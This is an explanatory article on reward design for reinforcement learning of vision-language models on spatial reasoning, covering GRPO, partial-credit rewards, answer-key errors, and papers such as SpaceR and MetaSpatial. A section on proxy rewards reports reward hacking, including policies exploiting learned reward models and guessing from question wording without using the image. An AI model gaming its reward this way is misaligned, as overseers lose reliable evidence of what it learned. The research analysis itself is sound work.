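# Reward design for reinforcement learning when correctness cannot be checked automatically: spatial reasoning in vision-language models

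## What must a reward tell a vision-language model, and how does training use it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. With language models, it has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Researchers now use the same method on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video along with text and answer in text. One aim is to improve spatial reasoning, the ability to judge where things are, how far apart they are, and what a person elsewhere in the room would see. In their survey *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that spatial reasoning lacks the clear reward signal of mathematics and code. Whether or not they are entirely right, much recent work is about finding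 something else to score.

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors. A projection module converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the image and question together and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Because it draws each token from a probability distribution, the same photograph and question can produce "left" on one try and "right" on the next. The model in training is therefore called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it might give, and training shifts those probabilities.

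### Spatial questions

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a test with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor scenes. It provides a good sample of spatial questions. Some are multiple-choice, such as whether a person standing by the stove and facing the fridge has the table to their left, to their right or behind them, or which of four named objects is closest to the sofa. Others require a number, such as the distance in metres between a keyboard and a television. *SpatialMind* (2026) still reports results on these question types.

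Some questions require the model to reason from a viewpoint other than the camera's. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi et al., 2026) gives examples in which an X marks a spot on the floor, and the model must say whether an object would be nearer or farther, or to the left or right, for someone who moved there. According to *LeRF* (2026), VLMs often answer such questions from the camera's viewpoint anyway.

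In Yang and colleagues' 2024 test, people averaged 79% and the best model scored 33 percentage points lower. The team manually reviewed 163 of that model's errors and attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning, rather than to failing to recognise an object or misunderstanding the question.

A program can check a multiple-choice answer by testing whether it exactly matches the correct one. Exact matching works less well for distances, because it rejects an answer of 2.9 metres when the true distance is 3.0, even though the error is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Yang and colleagues therefore give partial credit based on relative error.

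### Imitation, outcomes and steps

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate supplied answers, often with the reasoning written out, by raising the probability of each token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the trainer supplies only a reward, a number that grades each one. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes three kinds of training: SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgment using a program that grades the answers. Many projects combine them. *LeRF* starts with SFT to teach the model to place a coordinate frame in the image, then uses reinforcement learning on spatial questions to improve the reasoning that uses the frame.

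The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training open language models. It means training in which a program scores each answer against a known correct one, where earlier methods had used a learned reward model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HopChain*, write the version for VLMs as

$$R(o,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o \text{ is equivalent to } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

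where $o$ is the model's response and $a$ the stored answer. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. The image does not appear in $R$ at all. The checker compares a response with a stored answer, so the picture affects the reward only insofar as using it helps the model to get the answer right. On a left-or-right question with balanced answers, a coin flip earns the reward half the time.

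This is an outcome reward, one that depends only on the final answer. A process reward also scores intermediate steps, such as locating an object correctly. In one *HopChain* example, a model has to find the total number of dots on a group of ladybirds. It counts 2, 4, 3, 6 and 7 and answers 22, but the correct counts are 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 19. An outcome reward gives this answer 0, the same as a wild guess. A process reward could give credit for the two ladybirds it counted correctly.

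A reward for final answers can also make the opposite error, giving a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as careful work, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Outcome rewards are also sparse, and *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) gives this as the reason for a recent move towards rewarding steps. But a process reward for reasoning about an image requires annotations or another model to check the steps. *HopChain* instead keeps the outcome reward and builds questions in which each step depends on the last, so that a correct final number usually requires correct steps.

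### The GRPO update

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made GRPO widely known by applying it to a base model without prior SFT, which raised the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

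Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares answers with one another. For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers from the current policy (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*). A scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

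$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With four answers the arithmetic is easy to follow:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.087 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | no signal |

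(These figures use the population standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, do. The sample version would turn ±1 into ±0.87.)

With an outcome reward, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative one. If other answers in the group answer the ladybird question correctly, training makes the two correct counts in the failed answer less likely, along with the three wrong ones.

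A clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. For each token GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

so a token with a positive advantage earns no further credit once $\rho$ passes $1+\varepsilon$. *DAPO* (2025), a later recipe for large training runs, works through the usual setting of $\varepsilon=0.2$. A token that starts at a probability of 1% earns credit only up to 1.2%. A token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, which is no ceiling. Unlikely tokens, and with them unusual lines of reasoning, therefore gain ground slowly, and *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 to give them more room.

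The last term in the GRPO objective is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. GRPO subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the policy and a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning, to keep the policy near its starting point. The multiple was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Some later recipes, including those in *DAPO* and *HopChain*, omit the penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary.

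### What GRPO can and cannot supply

GRPO only ranks the rewards it receives. Bay and Yearick write that the algorithm "does not decide truth by itself" but takes its rewards from a checker. Suppose the stored answer to a question swaps left and right, and two of four sampled answers agree with it. Those two get +1 each, and training reinforces them as strongly as it would have reinforced correct answers.

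Because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. *DAPO* gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which produces the same advantages as giving 1 and 0. In the third row of the table, the scorer rates one poor answer 0.3 and three others 0.1, and the advantages are the same as for one correct answer and three wrong ones. Small differences in a graded reward should therefore reflect real differences in quality, because GRPO can turn them into advantages as large as those for right and wrong answers.

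A group of answers gives no training signal when all its rewards are equal, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick prove that the update on a question points towards the correct answers and away from the incorrect ones, scaled by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With $k$ correct answers out of $G$, that factor is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four answers are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none are. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that all the rewards are equal is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight therefore give no signal.

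This waste can be large. Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups were silent when using groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. The share varies with the data and the reward. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports 15.75% in one run on judging image quality. *DAPO* discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *MR-IQA-2* got slightly better results with this method, but it took 1.87 times as many sampled answers and about 40% more training time, and the team went back to plain GRPO. Partial credit can also reduce the waste by breaking ties, but this helps only if the better answer gets the higher reward.

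### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a score that training maximises in place of the intended goal. Even the 1-or-0 check is a proxy if the goal is a model that works out the layout of a room, because it checks only the answer. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while performance on the intended task stays the same or gets worse.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

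$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of scores is hackable if moving from one policy to another can improve the first score while worsening the second. If no two policies do this, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values them at 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the owner.

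The same test applies to a VLM. One policy might inspect the image and answer 70% of questions correctly, while another guesses from the wording and gets 75% because the questions follow a pattern. A checker of final answers scores the second policy higher, even though anyone who wants the model to use the image would prefer the first.

The definition concerns what could happen, so a hackable proxy may still work well in a given run. It is also very demanding. Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards form an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. For finite sets of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds in correcting the original theorem. The finite result is of limited help for VLMs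 because training adjusts their probabilities continuously.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a standard almost no proxy can meet is too restrictive to be useful. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition is closer to what an experimenter can observe, but it excludes runs in which the proxy reward rises and performance on the true task stays the same. Either way, experimenters have to measure the true task separately from the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for VLMs, using a stronger model as the judge.

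The KL penalty can also limit the damage from a flawed proxy by keeping the trained model near the base policy, if the proxy is trustworthy mainly for the kind of answers that policy gives. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a different measure of distance, which they find works better than KL. Their result complicates the case for dropping the penalty. *DAPO* dropped it for mathematics problems with integer answers, where checking the answer comes close to measuring the real goal, but the risk is greater with a looser proxy.

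*DeepSeek-R1* used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because policies had hacked such models during large-scale training. It did use them for general helpfulness, which no program could check, but only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps of the last training stage.

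## Which parts of spatial reasoning can be checked automatically?

Yu and colleagues call reinforcement learning for spatial reasoning "a challenging and open problem" because it lacks a clear reward signal. Their survey describes two responses. Some teams run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. RoboRefer, a robotics model, first learns from depth data and spatial questions, then from multi-step reasoning problems during reinforcement learning. Other teams skip SFT and design a reward for the spatial task itself, such as one based on the overlap between predicted and annotated boxes.

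Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes it more likely that some sampled answers are right, so more groups of answers provide a training signal. But the reinforcement learning stage still needs a way to score answers, which SFT does not supply. Of the two responses, only the purpose-built rewards address the problem the survey raises.

One of the survey's own examples, *SpaceR* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict its claim. The paper trains a VLM on 91,000 spatial questions that it describes as having "verifiable answers".

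### Computing answers from a scanned room

The questions form a dataset called SR-91k, built from ScanNet, a collection of videos and 3D reconstructions of indoor rooms. Each labelled object in a reconstruction has a category and a bounding box, a 3D box drawn around it. A program picks objects, inserts their names into a question template and computes the answer from the scan.

| Question | How the program finds the answer | Answer format |
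|---|---|---|
| Which of four objects is closest to the target? | Compares their minimum distances to the target | Multiple choice |
| In which direction does an object lie? | Compares the centres of three objects' boxes | Multiple choice |
| In what order do four objects appear? | Looks up the first video frame showing each one | Multiple choice |
| How big is the object? | Takes its longest dimension from the scanned points | Centimetres |
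| How big is the room? | Fits an outline around the scanned points | Square metres |
| How far apart are two objects? | Samples points in both boxes and takes the smallest distance | Metres |
| How many objects of this type are there? | Reads the number from the annotations | Whole number |

A program can answer the direction question from only three positions. Suppose that, in coordinates seen from above, a person stands at a stove at (0, 0) and faces a fridge at (0, 3), with a table at (−2, 1). The person faces along $f=(0,3)$ and the table lies along $v=(-2,1)$. The quantity $f_xv_y-f_yv_x$ equals 6, and a positive value means the table is to the person's left. The angle between the two directions is about 63 degrees, well below the 135 degrees at which VSI-Bench counts an object as behind the person.

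The program reads the layout from the scan's coordinates, while the model has to infer it from video frames alone. The model's answers can therefore be checked against the scan, much as answers to a mathematics problem are checked against an answer key.

A computed answer is useful only if the question has one clear answer. When Yang and colleagues built VSI-Bench, they discarded relative-distance questions if two options were within 15 cm of each other, or 30 cm in rooms larger than 40 square metres. They also discarded direction questions that fell too close to a boundary, such as the one between left and behind. Ouyang and colleagues dropped walls, floors and ceilings. They also shuffled the position of the correct option and excluded videos that appear in VSI-Bench.

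They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, on SR-91k and 60,000 general questions. Reinforcement learning raised its VSI-Bench score from 34.4% to 45.6%, while SFT on the same data raised it to 41.6%. On STI-Bench, a test of positions and motion in video, reinforcement learning raised the score from 34.5% to 37.0%, while SFT lowered it to 30.2%. The reward included a bonus for drawing a map of the room, so the checked answers may not account for the whole gain. The checked answers were clearly important, though, because the model scored only 26.2% on VSI-Bench when trained without SR-91k.

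### Errors in the answer key

Scans can be wrong. *ReVSI* (2026) re-examined VSI-Bench, which computes most of its answers in much the same way as SR-91k. The paper found scans that missed objects clearly visible in the video, mislabeled objects or distorted their size.

Another problem is that the program computes each answer from the whole scan, but the model often sees only 16 or 32 frames. With 16 evenly spaced frames, all the objects needed were visible for only 55% of VSI-Bench relative-distance questions. The stored answer matched what the frames showed for 77% of counting questions and 28% of order-of-appearance questions. Ouyang and colleagues used 16 frames per video in training. If SR-91k resembles VSI-Bench in this respect, many of its questions are about objects the model never saw, and training rewards the model for guessing the answers.

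SpaceR scored 30.5% on *ReVSI*'s corrected questions, lower than its base model's 33.9%. *ReVSI* attributes the weak results of specialised models to noisy labels and biases in the scenes. Because it compares finished models, it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

Errors can also enter after the scan, when the answers are calculated. *ReSTI* (Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the answers in STI-Bench from their original sources. Of 2,064 questions, it kept the old answer value for 652, corrected 547, recomputed 583 after spelling out a missing or faulty convention, and excluded 282. For questions about where an object is relative to the camera, the original calculation for the ScanNet videos had combined object positions from one coordinate system with camera positions from another. The resulting positions were a median of 2.61 metres from the nearest real object,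 and one white table was 9.15 metres from where it should have been. After the correction, the median error was 0.006 metres.

STI-Bench is a test, but in training data the same mistake would be worse than random noise, because the wrong answers would follow a rule that a policy could learn. Human review helps but doesn't remove all uncertainty. At least two annotators reviewed every question in *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), a test built from ScanNet and its successor ScanNet++, but the paper still warns that labels recording which objects touch or hide one another can be uncertain.

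### Three gaps

The survey and SpaceR disagree less than they appear to. SpaceR used scanned rooms, asked spatial questions with short answers, and mostly left the written reasoning unscored. Each of these conditions avoids a different problem.

**Ordinary images have no geometric labels.** A photograph does not record depth. Yu and colleagues note that precise spatial annotation is costly and that 3D data are far less plentiful and varied than images. An ordinary photograph therefore usually has no stored answer for distances, object sizes, room areas or what someone standing elsewhere would see. But people can count chairs or note the order in which objects appear by watching a video, and 2D boxes are enough to determine which of two objects is further left in the picture. Computer-generated puzzles come with a solution. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a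 video generator on mazes by comparing the path the generator draws with the known one.

**Free-form answers have many correct wordings.** Examples include scene descriptions, explanations, directions in a person's own words and answers to open questions such as "Where is the lamp?" Even the wording of a count can vary. *Learn 3D VQA Better with Active Selection and Reannotation* (2025) found that ScanQA, a set of questions about scanned rooms, sometimes stores an answer as "2 chairs" where "2" would do, so a check for an exact match would reject "2" even though it is correct.

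SpaceR's spatial questions avoid this by asking for a letter or a number. For the free-form questions in its general data, the reward is the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure shared words and phrases. Suppose the stored answer is "left of the sofa". By the usual ROUGE formula, the wrong answer "right of the sofa" gets 0.72 and the correct "to the left side of the couch" gets 0.44, so training on this reward would favour the wrong answer.

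Changing a question's format can sometimes make its answer automatically checkable. The same route can be described in many ways, so the route questions in VSI-Bench supply the landmarks and leave blanks for the turns, which the model fills with "turn left", "turn right" or "turn back". A program can check these answers, although people had to write the routes.

**A correct final answer does not show that the reasoning was sound.** This applies to every task in SR-91k, however accurate the scan. *Smooth Operator* (Jiao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) prints a response to a question about how many trash bins a room contains. The reasoning mentions a bed, a desk and a closet, and estimates the length of the bed, but it never mentions a bin, and the response still gets full marks. The same sentences appear in the room-size example printed with it, so this may be a copying mistake in the figure, but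 an outcome reward would still reward such a response. A model can also reach a correct answer without using the image.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly supervise the reasoning. Training clearly improved SpaceR's answers, but the written reasoning added little to them. SpaceR scored 45.6% on VSI-Bench when it reasoned first and 45.0% when it answered immediately. On three general video tests, reasoning lowered its scores by 1.4 to 2.9 points.

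*Faithful GRPO* (2026) addresses this problem by constraining the reasoning during training. Across seven spatial benchmarks, it reports better reasoning and higher average accuracy than the same training without the constraints. Checking reasoning therefore need not reduce accuracy, but it requires some way to score the steps.

### Partial credit for numbers

For numerical answers, SpaceR's reward is the partial-credit score that Yang and colleagues devised for VSI-Bench. For a true value $y$ and an answer $\hat y$, it is

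$$R_{\text{num}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta}\mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y}\le 1-\theta\right),\qquad \theta\in\{0.50,0.55,\dots,0.95\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The program tests the answer against ten tolerances, from 50% error down to 5% in steps of five percentage points, and adds 0.1 to the reward for each one the answer meets. Suppose the true distance is 2.00 metres and the model answers 2.24. The error is 12%, so the answer meets the eight tolerances from 50% to 15% and fails the 10% and 5% ones. The reward is 0.8, whereas a reward that required an exact match would be 0.

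However, the reward still changes in steps. Answers of 2.22, 2.24, 2.27 and 2.29 metres all get 0.8, so a group of these four gives GRPO no signal. If the first answer were 3 centimetres lower, at 2.19, its reward would be 0.9. Its advantage would then be +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58, the same values as if one answer had been right and three wrong.

All errors above 50% get a reward of 0, so if the true distance is 2 metres, answers of 3.1 and 100 metres get the same reward. Dividing the error by the true value also makes low guesses safer than high ones. If the distance is equally likely to be 1 or 2 metres, guessing 1 gets an average reward of 0.55 and guessing 2 gets 0.50.

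*ReVSI* points out that the same division makes the reward stricter at short range. A 20 cm error receives a reward of 0.7 at a distance of 1 metre and 1.0 at 5 metres. This scoring may suit a question about the size of a room better than one about whether a robot can reach a cup.

Partial credit also raises the score for some guesses. In VSI-Bench, 53% of the counting answers are "2", but always answering "2" scores 62% because it gets some credit when the true count is close to 2.

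*Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts* (2026) still uses the ten tolerances to train on 10,000 questions about rooms. Other recent work replaces the stepped reward with a continuous one. *World2VLM* (2026) gives full reward for small errors, then lowers the reward linearly to 0 as the error grows. *Reinforcing Dual-Path Reasoning in Spatial Vision Language Models* (2026) uses an exponentially smoothed relative error and, like *DAPO*, discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward.

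### A reward that tightens during training

Jiao and colleagues start from the problem of near misses: under exact matching, a group in which every answer is slightly off is silent. Their replacement is the Smooth Numerical Reward Activation operator (SNRA), which turns the squared error $e=(\hat y-y)^2$ into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde r=\frac{2}{1+\exp(k\,e)}$$

A perfect answer gets 1, and the reward falls smoothly as the error grows. The sharpness $k$ sets how quickly it falls. During training, $k$ rises from about 1 to about 100 along an S-shaped curve, with the fastest change halfway through. For a true distance of 2.00 metres, the rewards work out as follows:

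| Answer | Ten tolerances | SNRA, $k=1$ | SNRA, $k=50$ | SNRA, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 m | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2.24 m | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 3.00 m | 0.1 | 0.54 | about 0 | about 0 |

Early in training, an answer that is a metre off still earns about half the full reward, so the policy can learn to move in the right direction. By the end, an error of about 10 cm halves the reward. One weakness of the formula is that, unlike relative error, it depends on the unit. An error of 3 cm gives $e=0.0009$ in metres and $e=9$ in centimetres. At $k=1$, the first earns almost the full reward and the second almost none, so questions about sizes and distances need a common scale.

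Jiao and colleagues also give partial credit for answers that are not measurements. A direction one step away from the correct one gets 0.5, and a count off by one gets about 0.37. For order of appearance, the score is the share of pairs in the right order, so swapping two neighbours in a list of four gives 5/6. They convert these scores into errors and put them through the same formula.

The other half of their method changes GRPO, which can give the best of several bad answers a large advantage. Absolute-Preserving GRPO (AP-GRPO) multiplies each advantage by the answer's own reward:

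$$A'_i=A_i\,\tilde r_i^{\,\alpha}$$

with $\alpha=1$ in the main experiments. For four poor answers with rewards of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, AP-GRPO shrinks the advantages from +1.73 and −0.58 to +0.52 and −0.06, so the group has much less influence. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer keeps its +1.73 and the wrong ones drop to 0. Training still reinforces the right answer but no longer pushes directly against the wrong ones.

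The multiplier is never greater than 1, so it can only shrink an advantage, and it cannot restore the signal in a silent group, where every advantage is already 0. The formula therefore does not support Jiao and colleagues' description of it as a way to recover the signal from near misses. Their appendix states that the multiplier filters out gradients from low-quality near misses. If near misses do become useful, it is because the smooth reward breaks ties between them.

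The team trained on 50,000 questions from existing spatial datasets, including SR-91k, and sampled eight answers per question. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they report these VSI-Bench scores:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 49.7% |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 54.4% |
| GRPO, SNRA with fixed $k$ | 53.8% |
| AP-GRPO, SNRA with fixed $k$ | 55.4% |
| AP-GRPO, SNRA with $k$ rising in a straight line | 58.9% |
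| AP-GRPO, SNRA with $k$ rising along an S-curve | 60.0% |

The smooth reward did not help on its own. It scored 0.6 points below the right-or-wrong reward, a difference small enough to be noise, and took 390 steps to get close to its best accuracy, compared with 310 for the right-or-wrong reward. Adding AP-GRPO raised the score by 1.6 points. Tightening the reward during training added another 4.6 points, most of the improvement, and the full method needed 130 steps to get close to its best accuracy.

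This sequence has no run of ordinary GRPO with the tightening reward, so we cannot tell from it whether AP-GRPO is necessary once $k$ rises. The paper lists a score for $\alpha=0$, which turns AP-GRPO back into GRPO, but that score is 54.4%, identical to the result for the right-or-wrong reward, and may come from the same run. The sequence also omits the ten-tolerance reward, a more realistic baseline for numerical questions than right-or-wrong scoring. Jiao and colleagues list SpaceR at 43.5%, but it was trained on different data, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two rewards compare.

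The full method nearly matched the 60.6% scored by VST-7B-SFT, a model trained by imitation on 4.1 million examples, about 80 times as many as the full method used. Compared with the starting model, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 86.4% on CV-Bench, a test of basic 2D and 3D perception, but only from 36.0% to 39.6% on MindCube, where the model has to work out a scene's layout from a few partial views.

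## Can comparing groups of answers replace a known correct answer?

GRPO judges each answer relative to the rest of its group, but it only compares rewards that something else supplies. For this, SpaceR and similar projects compare each answer with one computed from a scan. In *MetaSpatial*, Pan and Liu (2025) write that they adopt GRPO "in the absence of ground-truth labels" and count the removal of such labels among GRPO's benefits, but their rewards still come from a set of programmed checks and another AI model.

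### Scoring a room layout

MetaSpatial trains a VLM to furnish a room. The model receives a picture of the room, a list of objects with their sizes and materials, and the user's wishes, such as a dining table in the centre. It writes out its reasoning and a position for each object, then revises the layout over several turns. Many layouts would be acceptable, so there is no single correct one to store. The reward for a layout is

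$$R=R_{\text{render}}+0.5\,R_{\text{format}}-0.2\,C-0.2\,V$$

The format score $R_{\text{format}}$ is 0 if the reasoning and layout are not inside the required tags, 0.1 if a program cannot read the layout, 0.5 if the number of objects is wrong, and 1 if everything passes. $C$ is the share of objects that overlap another object, and $V$ is the share that break a placement rule, for example by floating or sticking through a wall. For $R_{\text{render}}$, a graphics program draws the furnished room and OpenAI's GPT-4o grades the picture from 1 to 10 on each of realism, function, choice of furniture, colours and atmosphere. $R_{\text{render}}$ is the sum of these five grades divided by 50.

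| Model | Format | GPT-4o score | Overlapping | Misplaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 79.0% | 100% | −0.27 |
| The same, trained | 0.49 | 0.18 | 68.5% | 100% | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.35 | 38.2% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| The same, trained | 0.98 | 0.58 | 13.7% | 76.2% | 0.89 |

(Pan and Liu print −0.09 for the trained 3B model, but their formula gives +0.09.)

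Training clearly raised the reward, but its effect on spatial reasoning more generally is harder to judge because every column in the table is part of the reward. The fall in overlaps is the most convincing result, since overlap is defined geometrically and doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgment. This fall also seems to come mainly from the geometric penalties. When Pan and Liu trained the 7B model without those penalties, 35.0% of objects still overlapped, compared with 17.5% when they kept the penalties and dropped GPT-4o's grades. Training without the grades still raised GPT-4o's score from 0.35 to 0.45.

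The published equations define the advantage of the layout at turn $t$ as $\gamma^tR$, its reward multiplied by a discount for later turns. They never subtract the group's mean, so they don't compare the answers in a group. Two first-turn layouts with rewards of 0.5 and 0.9 would both become more likely, whereas GRPO would make the first less likely. The text mentions group baselines, so the code may subtract the mean. Either way, the checks and GPT-4o provide the information about what makes a good layout.

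### Comparing an image with its mirror image

Wang and Ling (2025) make more use of groups in *SVQA-R1*, published three months after MetaSpatial. They flip each training image horizontally and compare the model's answers about the two versions. Flipping swaps left and right but leaves distances, counts and front-to-back order unchanged.

When an image is mirrored, its question and answer have to change too, so Wang and Ling had GPT-4o rewrite them. At first it often swapped the words "left" and "right" mechanically, which produced contradictory pairs. They then told it to check that each new answer fitted a mirrored scene. They report that most pairs were then correct, but give no error rate.

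So SVQA-R1 has a reference answer for every question, original or mirrored. The original answers come from VQASynth, software that generates spatial questions and answers from images, and the mirrored ones come from GPT-4o. Training uses both sets just as it would use answers written by people.

Half of the reward is for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The other half measures how similar the answer is to the reference, using Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the sentences have little in common. This lets "couch" earn a high score when the reference is "sofa", whereas counting shared words would give it no credit.

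For spatial questions, however, similar meaning is often not enough to make an answer correct. "The lamp is left of the sofa" and "The lamp is right of the sofa" differ by one word, and "left" and "right" appear in much the same contexts, so the two sentences are likely to have similar embeddings. Wang and Ling write that the score can also measure numerical differences, but cosine similarity does not guarantee that "2.1 metres" will score higher than "20 metres" when the reference is "2 metres".

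GRPO rescales the rewards, so a narrow gap between right and wrong answers is harmless as long as the right ones always score higher. But wording also affects the score. If the reference is "The lamp is to the left of the sofa", the wrong answer "The lamp is to the right of the sofa" may well score higher than the correct one-word answer "Left". GRPO would then reinforce the wrong answer.

### What the mirror penalty does

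Wang and Ling call their version of the algorithm Spatial-GRPO. It samples eight answers to the original question and eight to the mirrored one, then takes the difference between the average similarity scores:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)-\text{mean}(\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_G)$$

Here $s_i$ are the scores for the original image and $\hat s_i$ those for the mirrored one. The algorithm takes whichever group did better and subtracts $\eta|\Delta|$ from each answer in it that scored above a threshold $\delta$. The main experiments use $\eta=1$ and $\delta=0.5$. The reasoning is that a model that understands the scene should do about equally well on both versions, so a large gap suggests lucky guesses.

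But GRPO then normalises each group separately, which can cancel the penalty or make it penalise the better answers instead. The examples below are not from Wang and Ling's paper; they apply the published equations to invented scores, with four answers per group and equal format scores.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.45 |
| Mirrored average | 0.40 | 0.30 |
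| Gap | 0.20 | 0.4125 |
| Scores after the penalty | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3875, 0.3875, 0.3875, 0.45 |
| Advantages without it | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Advantages with it | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

In example A, the penalty changes nothing. In example B, it is larger than the difference between the good answers and the poor one, so the order reverses and training reinforces the worst answer in the group. If all the scores are above 0.5, the penalty lowers them equally and has no effect. With more varied scores, it can shift the advantages without reversing them.

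In all of these cases, the penalty depends only on the two averages, not on whether a particular answer agrees with its mirrored counterpart. It also doesn't change the weaker group's rewards, so it gives the model no extra incentive to improve on the version where it does worse.

Wang and Ling nevertheless report a gain from Spatial-GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested it on Q-Spatial++, a set of 101 questions about horizontal distances between objects in photographs. An answer succeeds if it is within a factor of two of the measured distance, so if the true distance is 2 metres, any answer between 1 and 4 metres passes.

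| Training | Success rate | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to think first | 21.78% | 22 |
| None, without that prompt | 48.51% | 49 |
| Format reward only | 33.66% | 34 |
| Similarity reward only | 49.50% | 50 |
| Format and similarity | 52.48% | 53 |
| Format, similarity and Spatial-GRPO | 58.42% | 59 |

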